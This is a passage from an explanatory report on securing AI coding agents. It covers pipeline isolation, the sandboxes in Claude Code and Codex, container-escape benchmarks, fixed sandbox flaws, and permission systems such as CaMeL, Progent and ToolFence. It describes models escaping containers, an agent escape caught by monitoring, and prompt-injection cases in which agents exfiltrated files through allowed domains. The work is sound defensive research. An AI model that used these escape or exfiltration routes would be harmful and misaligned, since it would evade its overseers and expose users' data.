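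LiteLLM decided to run its unit tests, integration tests, security scans and releases in four isolated environments. The pipeline can then send the scanner a copy of the code and wait for a result. The scanner can still wrongly report that malicious code is clean, but it can't change the release or steal the publishing credentials. Teams should pin the scanner like any other dependency, but they still need current data on newly discovered flaws. Many scanners can download that data separately from program updates.

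The October attack shows the limits of separating the steps. The attacker had the owner's token and could switch off the protections around a release. LiteLLM had started signing its Docker images after March, but in October its own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version. LiteLLM has since stopped signing with a stored key, so an attacker can no longer steal that key. A hijacked pipeline could still sign a malicious release, so the final approval should come from a system that the GitHub owner's account cannot change.

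**The agent should not be able to write to the logs.** The scaffold should record each action and send a copy to storage that the agent's account cannot access. Administrators' actions should be logged the same way. In October the attacker disabled protections on the repository that controls LiteLLM's releases. This change was conspicuous, and an outside monitor could have held the next release because of it. Read access to the logs should also be limited, because logs can contain passwords and keys, as in the guardrail bug.

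**A tested way to stop a run.** OpenAI's monitoring caught the September escape within minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed. On October 21, LiteLLM learned of the malicious release shortly before 6 a.m. Pacific time and got the PyPI packages frozen by 6:23, but the Docker images stayed up until 7:20 because the team had to wake the people who had access to that registry. A rehearsal outside working hours would probably have revealed the access problem. The rehearsal should include every place where the company publishes software, and the person on call should carry it out using only their normal access.

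## Sandboxes for coding agents

A sandbox blocks certain actions whether or not anyone has noticed a problem, whereas a monitor limits harm only if someone acts on its alarm in time. Claude Code and Codex both include a sandbox, which is on by default in Codex but which users have to turn on in Claude Code.

### What happens when a sandboxed command runs

Both products use restrictions built into the operating system, mainly Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux. When the agent runs a shell command, the scaffold starts it inside these restrictions, and every program the command starts inherits them. The operating system then controls what those programs can do while they run, whereas an allowlist checks the command's text beforehand.

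Anthropic's Claude Code lets a sandboxed command write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folder the user has added. Even in the project folder, the command can't change certain files that developer tools load automatically, such as the agent's own settings. Otherwise it could plant an instruction there that later runs outside the sandbox. But a command can read almost the whole computer, including saved credentials, because the sandbox has no built-in list of credential files to block.

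Sandboxes also limit how commands interact with other programs. On a Mac, for example, a sandboxed command can't control another application, which would run with the user's full access. Anthropic warns that letting a command communicate with Docker, which manages containers on many developers' machines, effectively gives it access to the host computer.

A sandboxed command cannot reach the network directly. Its traffic goes through a proxy outside the sandbox, which checks the destination's name against a list of allowed domains. The list starts empty, and Claude Code normally asks the user the first time a command needs a new domain. In auto mode, the classifier decides instead.

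File and network limits depend on each other. A command with unrestricted network access could send out a private key, and one that can change any file might tamper with a program that has network access.

Codex has similar limits on writing but is stricter about the network. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, commands can write to the project and temporary folders and have no network access by default. Codex recommends a read-only mode for folders without version control, where bad edits are harder to undo. *Harness Engineering* (2026), which compares the source code of eleven coding agents, calls Codex's sandbox the most serious investment of its kind in the group.

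Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's built-in file and web tools follow permission rules instead, and MCP servers on the user's machine run with the user's full access, so turning on the sandbox would not have protected a user from postmark-mcp. Codex also leaves MCP servers to enforce their own limits, but OpenAI's *Sandbox* says the Codex sandbox covers the agent's built-in file operations.

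### Who can widen the limits

Some tools don't work inside a sandbox, so both products allow exceptions. When a command fails in Claude Code's sandbox, the model can request to rerun it outside. The user usually has to approve the retry, but an existing allow rule for the command approves it automatically. A developer who chose "don't ask again" for a test command, possibly months before turning the sandbox on, may therefore have already allowed it to run outside the sandbox. Users can turn these retries off.

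They can also list commands that always run outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that if such a command runs a script in the project folder, Claude can edit the script and then run it with the user's full access. Unless the user's company has made the sandbox compulsory, a project's own settings file can add commands to this list, so a stranger who wrote the project can help decide what the sandbox covers. The added commands still go through the usual permission checks.

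By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if the sandbox cannot start, for instance because a required program is missing. It also has no sandbox on Windows unless the user runs it inside a Linux environment. Administrators can make Claude Code refuse to start in these cases.

Codex users can switch to full access, which removes both file and network limits. Allowing only network access is probably more common, because UT Austin points out that package installations fail without it. In the June 2026 documentation, turning on the network for local commands gives them unrestricted outbound access unless the user also enables a separate filter. So a developer who only wants to install one package can remove the whole network limit by mistake. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes newer profiles that combine file and network rules in one policy, which should make this mistake less likely.

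Codex's cloud version avoids the problem by installing packages while the network is on, then removing any stored secrets and taking the environment offline before the agent starts. OpenAI lets its own staff use only the two sandboxed modes and requires approval before Codex contacts an unfamiliar domain.

### What each kind of isolation shares with the host

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls access to files, memory and hardware. The main difference between a container and a virtual machine is that the agent's programs use the host's kernel in a container but a separate kernel in a virtual machine.

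| | Shared with the host | Separate | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system restrictions | Kernel, installed programs and most readable files | Little, but the system limits writing and network use | Some tools fail |
| Container | Kernel, and any folders or credentials the user connects | Files and running programs | Easy to configure badly |
| Virtual machine | Physical hardware, and any folders or credentials the user connects | Kernel, files and running programs | Slower to start and harder for security software to inspect |

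*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) tested five products and found that they differ in how they separate programs from the host's kernel. Inside the container product, programs saw the same kernel version as the host. Three products based on microVMs, which are small virtual machines that start quickly, each had their own kernel. The fifth, gVisor, puts a substitute kernel between the program and the real one. A program that exploits a kernel flaw from an ordinary container attacks the host's kernel directly, while one in a virtual machine would still have to break out of the software that runs the machine.

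Operating-system restrictions such as Seatbelt are harder to rank. In *SideKernel*, Prasakis (2026) accepts that microVMs isolate programs better than containers, but argues that a comparison with Seatbelt depends on the attack and on how well each product is built. A narrow Seatbelt policy may be safer than a virtual machine connected to the user's entire home folder.

Anthropic isolates code differently in different products. According to *How we contain Claude across products*, the claude.ai chatbot runs code in gVisor containers on the company's servers. Claude Cowork, which is for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine on the user's computer, because Anthropic doesn't expect office workers to judge shell commands.

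Anthropic first ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, but any failure at start-up made Cowork unusable. The company moved the agent's main program and local MCP servers back to the host, leaving only code execution inside. Corporate security teams also complained that their software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

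### How well sandboxes hold

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts in Claude Code by 84%. With fewer prompts, developers might read each one more carefully. But the figure measures convenience, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped or whether people made better decisions about the remaining prompts.

The most informative public test of escapes comes from *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (2026), by Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute. The researchers gave models a shell inside a container and asked them to retrieve a hidden text from the host machine. Each of the 18 tasks contained a known weakness, such as a badly configured container or an unpatched kernel. The whole test ran inside a virtual machine so that a successful escape could do no harm.

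Each model made five attempts at every task. In the original tests, GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of attempts. The paper gives 49% for Claude Opus 4.5 in one place and 56% in another. Neither model solved any task in the two hardest groups.

Within about two months, Claude Mythos Preview had solved every task at least once. This 100% is not comparable with the earlier figure of about half, because the two measure different things. Mythos Preview still failed 14 times, which implies a success rate of about 84% if it made all 90 attempts. It also had 40 times the token budget of the earlier models. By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each succeeded about two-thirds of the time with the larger budget. The improvement is still large, and Mythos Preview's rate may understate its ability, because it crashed the sandbox in all 14 failures.

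These rates show that a strong model will usually find a known weakness left in a container. They don't measure how often a model would escape from a patched and carefully configured one, because the researchers planted the weaknesses. But weaknesses are also easy to leave by accident. While building the test, the researchers left four unplanned ways out, including default login credentials, and the models found them.

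Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat ordinary Docker isolation as insufficient. They cite the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which recommends, at a minimum, a virtual machine with a container inside it. The test did not cover escapes from virtual machines, so the results support this advice only indirectly. It also did not cover the Seatbelt and bubblewrap sandboxes in Claude Code and Codex, or later models such as Claude Fable 5.1.

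*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reports that the hacking contest Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 had a category for coding agents, with Claude Code, Codex and Cursor as targets. Contestants had to cross a real security boundary during ordinary use, and the rules excluded modes with the protections switched off. They demonstrated flaws in all three products, although several of the entries against Claude Code and Codex used flaws that the vendor already knew about. The results don't show how common such flaws are, and the flaws were not necessarily in the sandboxes.

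### The flaws vendors have fixed

Several of the flaws fixed in 2025 and 2026 were in the software around the sandbox, and the isolation itself held.

One group of flaws let a project act before the user had agreed to trust it, as the bug in Claude Code's trust dialog did. Anthropic received three reports of such flaws between mid-2025 and January 2026, and Claude Code now waits for the user's answer before it reads a project's settings. Rashidi describes a related flaw, fixed in version 2.0.65, that could leak the user's Anthropic API key while a malicious project was loading.

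Another kind of flaw let a project change the sandbox's limits. Before version 2.1.285 of Claude Code, a project's settings could turn unsandboxed retries back on after the user had switched them off. Any project could also redirect sandboxed traffic to a different proxy, which would then do all the filtering. Claude Code now ignores a project's setting for retries, but it ignores the proxy setting only if the user's company has made the sandbox compulsory or locked the network rules.

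Until version 2.1.284, the proxy checked whether a website's name was allowed but not which address the name pointed to, so an allowed name could lead to a service on the user's own computer. The proxy now refuses most such connections.

Anthropic concludes that established isolation software has been dependable, and that the weakest part is often the one a company builds itself. OpenAI's package proxy only partly fits this pattern, because another company made it.

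### How an allowed website can carry data out

A list of allowed domains controls where traffic goes, but does little to control what the traffic contains or whose account receives it. Many websites that developers need also accept uploads, so an agent that can download a project from a code-hosting site may also be able to send files to an attacker's account there. Anthropic names github.com as a domain broad enough to create this risk.

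Outside researchers showed that an attacker could steal files from Claude Cowork through Anthropic's servers, which Cowork has to contact to work. They put a file containing hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account in the user's folder. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded other files from the folder to that account. The proxy allowed the upload because it went to an approved Anthropic address. Anthropic said that the sandbox had worked perfectly even though the data was exfiltrated.

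Anthropic now describes an allowed domain as permission to use every function available there. Its fix makes the proxy inspect traffic to Anthropic and reject any request that doesn't carry the login token issued to that Cowork session. Anthropic could do this because it runs the service and knows which token to expect. A company would find it much harder to do the same for every outside website its developers use. Claude Code's proxy normally can't see the contents of encrypted traffic, so a company that wants to check them has to supply its own proxy.

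### What the task itself exposes

Some risks remain however strong the isolation is. An agent has to read and change a program's code to fix it. If a planted instruction makes the agent add a backdoor, the sandbox will allow the edit because the file is inside the project. The developer may then run the altered program outside the sandbox or release it to customers. Isolation also doesn't keep the code from the AI company, since the agent sends the files it reads to the model.

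A development container protects the developer's machine outside it, but not what the developer puts inside. OpenAI warns that if Codex runs with full access in such a container, a malicious project can steal anything there, including the login for Codex itself. OpenAI recommends this arrangement only for trusted projects.

### Isolation compared with checking commands

The case for isolation is that it limits a command's effects without anyone having to predict them. The operating system's limits would still have applied to the disguised commands and altered environment variables that got past Cursor's allowlist. Lists of forbidden commands also have a poor record. Rashidi cites a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub, in which 69% to 98.6% were open to bypasses, depending on the type.

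Isolation also works when the user has been fooled. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic asked a colleague to run some ordinary-looking instructions in Claude Code. One step sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude carried it out in 24 of 25 runs. As with ShadowPrompt, a classifier would have had little to flag, because the instructions arrived as the user's own request. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and outbound access work in this situation. Claude Code's sandbox would have let a command read the credentials, but by default it would have prompted for permission before connecting to the unfamiliar address.

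Even with a sandbox, Claude Code still inspects commands, matching their text to help decide which ones may run outside it. Someone also has to choose which folders and domains to allow, and can choose badly.

In practice, many developers don't use a sandbox. They run agents on their everyday computers, with real projects and saved logins, and turn isolation off when it gets in the way. Prasakis surveyed 68 people who use coding agents and found that 26 (38%) currently used a sandbox, seven had stopped using one, and 35 had never used one. Of those 35, 60% had never considered it, and about a quarter thought the benefit wasn't worth the effort.

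The survey was small and informal. Prasakis recruited people through professional contacts, a start-up community and a university course, and a third of them worked in security, so sandbox use among developers in general may be lower. But the survey may also have undercounted use, because 26 respondents used Codex and some of them may not have realised that it had a sandbox. The reasons people gave are more useful than the exact percentage. Current and former users most often complained about network problems and having to set up their tools again, followed by difficulty sharing files.

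These complaints are about convenience, and better products can address many of them. Prasakis built SideKernel, a microVM sandbox for Macs, and checked it and four others for 23 features related to the complaints. SideKernel and Docker Sandboxes each had 19, and the other three had 12. Prasakis chose the features while developing SideKernel and recorded only whether each one existed. The comparison still suggests that a virtual machine on a developer's own computer need not be much harder to use than a lighter sandbox.

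### Which isolation suits which work

For a developer working on a familiar project, the built-in sandbox is a reasonable choice. It takes little effort and should reduce interruptions, and a mistake inside it can't overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. In Claude Code, the user should also block access to credential files and switch off unsandboxed retries. No one has published a measurement of how many real attacks this prevents.

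A coding agent should work on an unfamiliar project inside a virtual machine that holds no valuable files or logins. The project's author may have written the settings, tests and instructions that the agent will use, and the early-loading flaws show that just opening such a project has been risky. A container is better than working directly on the host, but the escape tests are a good reason not to rely on one to contain a strong model that has been turned against its user.

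An unattended agent needs to be isolated as a whole, because nobody is there to answer prompts. Anthropic says its shell sandbox alone is not sufficient for this, and recommends running all of Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or a stand-alone version of the sandbox. A short list of allowed websites matters as much as the type of isolation, since the agent can use a site it can reach to leak anything it can read. Someone should review the files the agent changed before running them elsewhere. On Linux, the stand-alone sandbox doesn't reliably protect the settings of projects that the agent creates or downloads during the session.

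Tests that ask a model to find and exploit flaws need the strictest isolation, because escape attempts are likely. They need at least a virtual machine, and every service the model can reach is part of the isolation boundary, as the Artifactory case showed.

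## Permissions limited to the task

A sandbox limits which files and networks an agent can reach, but it does little to limit what the agent can do with an account it has permission to use. If an agent's email login lets it read every message and write to anyone, an attacker who takes over the agent or its mail tool can do the same. A narrower permission might let the agent send one file to one customer this afternoon and do nothing else.

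*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes five levels at which a developer can apply least privilege: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the chosen tool, the details of the call (such as the recipient or amount), how much data the model gets back, and how much authority a helper agent receives. If a rule allows the mail tool without setting any other limits, the agent can send any number of messages, with any content, to any recipient.

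Developers can't rely on the model to choose the narrowest tool. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) cites a benchmark in which models often chose a more powerful tool than the task needed, especially after a temporary failure. Two research systems from 2025, CaMeL and Progent, enforce permission limits in software outside the model.

### CaMeL fixes the plan first

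Google DeepMind's CaMeL builds on a design that the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the design uses two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside material such as emails. A quarantined model reads the outside material but has no tools, so it can't act on an instruction planted there.

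The DeepMind researchers found a gap in this design. Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address, and text planted in the notes could make it return the attacker's address instead. The agent would then send the document to the attacker, even though it followed the correct plan.

CaMeL closes the gap by tracking where each value came from:

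1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a short program, written in a restricted form of Python, before the agent reads any outside data.
2. A special interpreter runs the program. When a step involves untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts what the program needs, such as an email address.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and who may read it. DeepMind calls these labels capabilities. A value derived from untrusted data is also labelled untrusted.
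4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. For example, the policy could always allow reading email but require the user's approval before sending anything to an unfamiliar address.

The threat model assumes that the user's request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy, and that an attacker may control anything the tools return. Under those assumptions, planted text cannot add a step to the plan. It can still influence which of the plan's branches the program takes, or put false information into a summary.

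### What CaMeL costs and what still gets through

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models. They adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks such as paying bills and managing email, so that one agent delegated work to several specialists. They tested each model on 949 attack cases in each setup. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it.

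The results behind this average differ widely by model. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1, but only 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. CaMeL therefore had little to prevent in the newest models on this test. A stronger reason to use CaMeL with these models is that a fixed set of attacks understates the risk, as Gray Swan's adaptive attacker showed in Anthropic's coding test.

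CaMeL's effect on task completion was clearer. On a separate benchmark of 112 professional tasks, it reduced the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing it, so the researchers had to add a description of each tool's output format before CaMeL could work reasonably well.

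The few attacks that still succeeded all exploited the handover between agents. In a demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. One agent fetched the records from a database, which contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent then put the summary into its request to a third agent, which handled messages. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed the planted instruction and also emailed the data to an outsider. Each agent was running CaMeL correctly, but the data lost its "untrusted" label as it passed between agents.

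Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this with multi-CaMeL, which sends instructions and data to the next agent separately and keeps the labels on the data. No attack in their test succeeded against it, and its completion rate on professional tasks was only 3.2 points lower than ordinary CaMeL's. They ran both versions without data policies, so the results measure how well a fixed plan works by itself. Good policies might stop more attacks but could also block more legitimate work.

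Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to restrict, because the effect of a click depends on what is on the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan with fallbacks for events such as a cookie notice appearing. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo tasks. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also get the agent to click an advertisement by disguising it as a cookie notice, because the plan already included closing cookie notices.

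### Progent checks each call against a policy

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets the agent plan as it goes but checks every tool call against a policy, which is a list of rules that allow or forbid a tool depending on the details of the call. A rule might allow Slack messages only to one named person. Progent applies "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. When it blocks a call, it tells the agent why, so that the agent can try another way to finish the task.

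A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and the list of tools, and can propose changes as the agent learns more. Progent compares the old and new policies using a solver, a program that can determine whether one set of logical conditions always implies another. Progent automatically accepts the new policy only if the old one already allowed every call that the new one allows. Any other change needs approval.

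Shi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. Alice asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the agent needs three more tools, and someone has to approve them. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, Progent automatically limits Slack messages to that name. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. No rule allows this, and if the instruction tricks the model into proposing one, the solver detects that the new policy is broader.

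The solver cannot check whether a broader policy is legitimate. In this example, the request for Slack access and the request to forward the inbox both come from emails, and the approver has to tell them apart.

The threat model is similar to CaMeL's, with an honest user and an attacker who can control what tools return. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the access the task requires, such as persuading an agent to book the attacker's hotel instead of another valid choice. They removed two such attacks from AgentDojo before testing.

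With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, a benchmark with ten types of agent, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Shi and colleagues report that the agents completed about as many tasks as before. Most of the ASB attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

In these tests, the researchers simulated a careless user who approved every expansion. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the results mainly show that a language model can write good policies for these tasks. The first policy alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.5%. With careful human review, no attacks succeeded, but the researchers assumed the reviewer would reject a malicious recipient, so this result partly follows from that assumption.

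*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that people make mistakes when writing Progent policies and that a malicious tool result could cause an update to loosen them. The second criticism seems to concern an earlier version of Progent, because it doesn't mention the solver, but it still applies wherever a user approves expansions automatically.

Shi and colleagues also connected Progent to agent software that developers use, including LangChain and OpenHands, and about 1% of attacks succeeded in those tests. The tests were still benchmarks with simulated accounts. There is little public evidence that any company uses CaMeL or Progent in a commercial product.

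### ToolFence limits how often a grant works

An agent can use the right mail or payment tool for a task and still send something to the wrong place. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) addresses this with grants that specify the tool, the required source of each important detail, the stage of the task, and how many times the agent may use the grant. If a user asks to pay the recipient named in a particular bill, ToolFence rejects an account number from any other source. It also rejects a second payment after the first has gone through.

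The table shows their results with Qwen3-max. The first column shows the share of AgentDojo tasks completed when there was no attack, and the others show the share of attacks that succeeded.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Planted text (AgentDojo) | Poisoned tool descriptions (MCPTox) | Long, multi-step attacks (AgentLAB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 38.1% | 76.3% |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0% | 12.3% | 35.2% |
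| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0% | 6.1% | 29.4% |

ToolFence took 1.63 times as long as an unprotected agent, while CaMeL took 12.95 times as long. These are large advantages, but ToolFence's developers ran the comparison themselves and did not include Progent. The last column shows that neither defence is close to reliably stopping attacks that unfold over many ordinary-looking steps.

The researchers also used banking tasks to test how much each limit contributed. When a grant specified only the tool, 89% of unauthorised calls got through. Checking the source of the details reduced this to 85%, adding the stage of the task reduced it to 45%, and adding a limit on uses reduced it to 6%. All legitimate calls still went through. However, the researchers had added repeated calls and calls made at the wrong stage to the test set, which favours the last two limits.

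### When narrow grants break useful work

The AgentDojo results probably make fixed plans and narrow policies look more practical than they are. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. They wrote 60 longer tasks that all require this and also require the agent to follow a helpful instruction from outside, such as a shop's request to log in before paying.

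CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks because it could not adapt its plan. Progent also did much worse, because the model writing its policies struggled to assign the right access when there were more tools. The researchers concluded that nearly all the defences they tested were far from ready for real use. This finding is more credible because some of the researchers had helped develop DRIFT, another defence that did badly.

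The main comparison used GPT-4o, and the results with Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 suggest that stronger models work better with CaMeL. But even an excellent planner can't write a complete plan if the next step depends on an unread email.

A system can avoid some of these failures by letting the agent ask for more access. In the ToolFence tests, a separate model reviewed such requests. In a test with another model, removing this step lowered the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, which was worse than with no defence.

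If a person reviews the requests instead, too many will cause approval fatigue. Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo needed approval, but the share is likely to be higher in everyday work because few AgentDojo tasks involve a change of plan.

Writing the policies is a burden too. CaMeL's designers acknowledge that users have to specify and maintain them, and Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he finds cloud permission rules hard to get right. Having a model write the policies saves effort, but someone still has to notice when they are wrong. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring how often a system blocks legitimate work and how much work it requires of users, as well as how many attacks it stops.

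A company can benefit from even a partial policy. It can start with a few fixed rules for the actions that would do the most damage, such as payments, messages to outsiders and deletions. Progent lets an organisation set rules that the model-written policy can't override. A rule that allows payments only to accounts on the supplier list is easy to write and check, and it remains useful if the model makes a mistake elsewhere.

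### Simpler rules for limiting an agent

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives developers a quick test. Until software can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It can reach private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

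The rule would forbid an unattended assistant that reads email from strangers, can search the whole inbox and can write to anyone. The developer could let it read only messages from trusted senders, remove its access to private data, or let it write only to trusted recipients. If the task needs all three, a person should approve the agent's actions. The rule would also have ruled out Cline's bug-sorting job, which read reports from anyone, had a route to credentials for publishing and could run commands.

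Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege. The rule doesn't limit how much private data an agent can read, and an agent that satisfies it can still make a serious mistake. It also would not have stopped postmark-mcp, a malicious email connector that needed no planted instruction.

The list of agent risks from OWASP (2025), a non-profit group that publishes software security guidance, covers more types of failure, including misuse of legitimate tools, abuse of credentials and compromised suppliers. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, OWASP's principle of "least agency" means giving an agent only the autonomy it needs for a safe, bounded task. An agent that only has to draft replies should therefore not be able to send them by itself, even if its login would allow it.

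OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly distinguishes having a valid credential from having permission for a particular action. On that view, a payment system should check whom an agent is acting for and whether the payment is part of the task, as well as whether the login works. The joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners adds a limit on how long permission lasts, since its warning about stale "allow" decisions would rule out checking an agent's permissions only at start-up.

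### Twenty invoices

An invented example shows how much a narrower credential can change. A company's agent has to email 20 invoices to 20 customers. The company's mailbox holds 40,000 messages, receives another 100 a day, and can send up to 2,000 a day under its mail provider's limit.

The company could give the mail tool either a 90-day credential for the full mailbox or a one-hour credential that can only send messages to the 20 customers. The table shows what a hijacked mail tool could do with each if nobody noticed. The last column adds a limit of one message per customer.

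| | Full mailbox, 90 days | Send-only, 20 recipients, one hour | With one message per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages it could read | 49,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Addresses it could write to | Any | 20 | 20 |
| Messages it could send | 180,000 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Hours of access | 2,160 | 1 | 1 |

A limit on uses is worth adding because, as the second column shows, a tool limited only by recipient and time could still send each customer 100 messages in an hour. The full-mailbox credential is also more dangerous than the message count suggests, because someone who can read new mail can often reset the passwords of other accounts.

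The credential's short lifetime protects the company even if its monitoring fails. If staff discovered the hijack after eight days, an attacker with the full credential could have read 40,800 messages and sent 16,000. The one-hour credential would have expired 191 hours before the discovery.

The mail tool must not be able to change these limits, so the mail provider should enforce them. If the provider doesn't offer a credential restricted this way, the company can run a small gateway that holds the full login and passes on only permitted messages. The gateway should take the list of customers from the accounts system, not from the agent, because a malicious email might lead the agent to add the wrong address. Since the full login is stored there, the company has to protect the gateway and keep the agent from modifying it.

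This arrangement will sometimes delay work. If one customer has a new address, that customer's invoice will fail until an employee confirms the change. That is one interruption for 20 invoices, and checking a new address before sending a bill is sensible anyway.

### What a tampered tool can still do

CaMeL and Progent check a call before it reaches the tool, so neither would have detected the hidden recipient that postmark-mcp added afterwards. The gateway in the invoice example sits between the tool and the mail provider, so it would have blocked that recipient if it also checked blind-copy recipients.

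Even the narrowest credential in the table allows one serious attack. A tampered tool could send all 20 customers a convincing invoice with the attacker's bank details. If the average invoice is for $1,500, the customers could lose $30,000 without the tool exceeding its permissions.

The company can prevent this attack by controlling the content as well. The accounts system could record a hash of each approved invoice, and the gateway could write the email from a fixed template and attach only a file whose hash matches an approved invoice for that customer. The agent could then no longer add a personal note, which is a small loss for a routine invoice. This kind of check isn't possible for a sales email that has to be different each time. A person would need to read the version the gateway is about to send, because a tampered tool could show the agent a different one.
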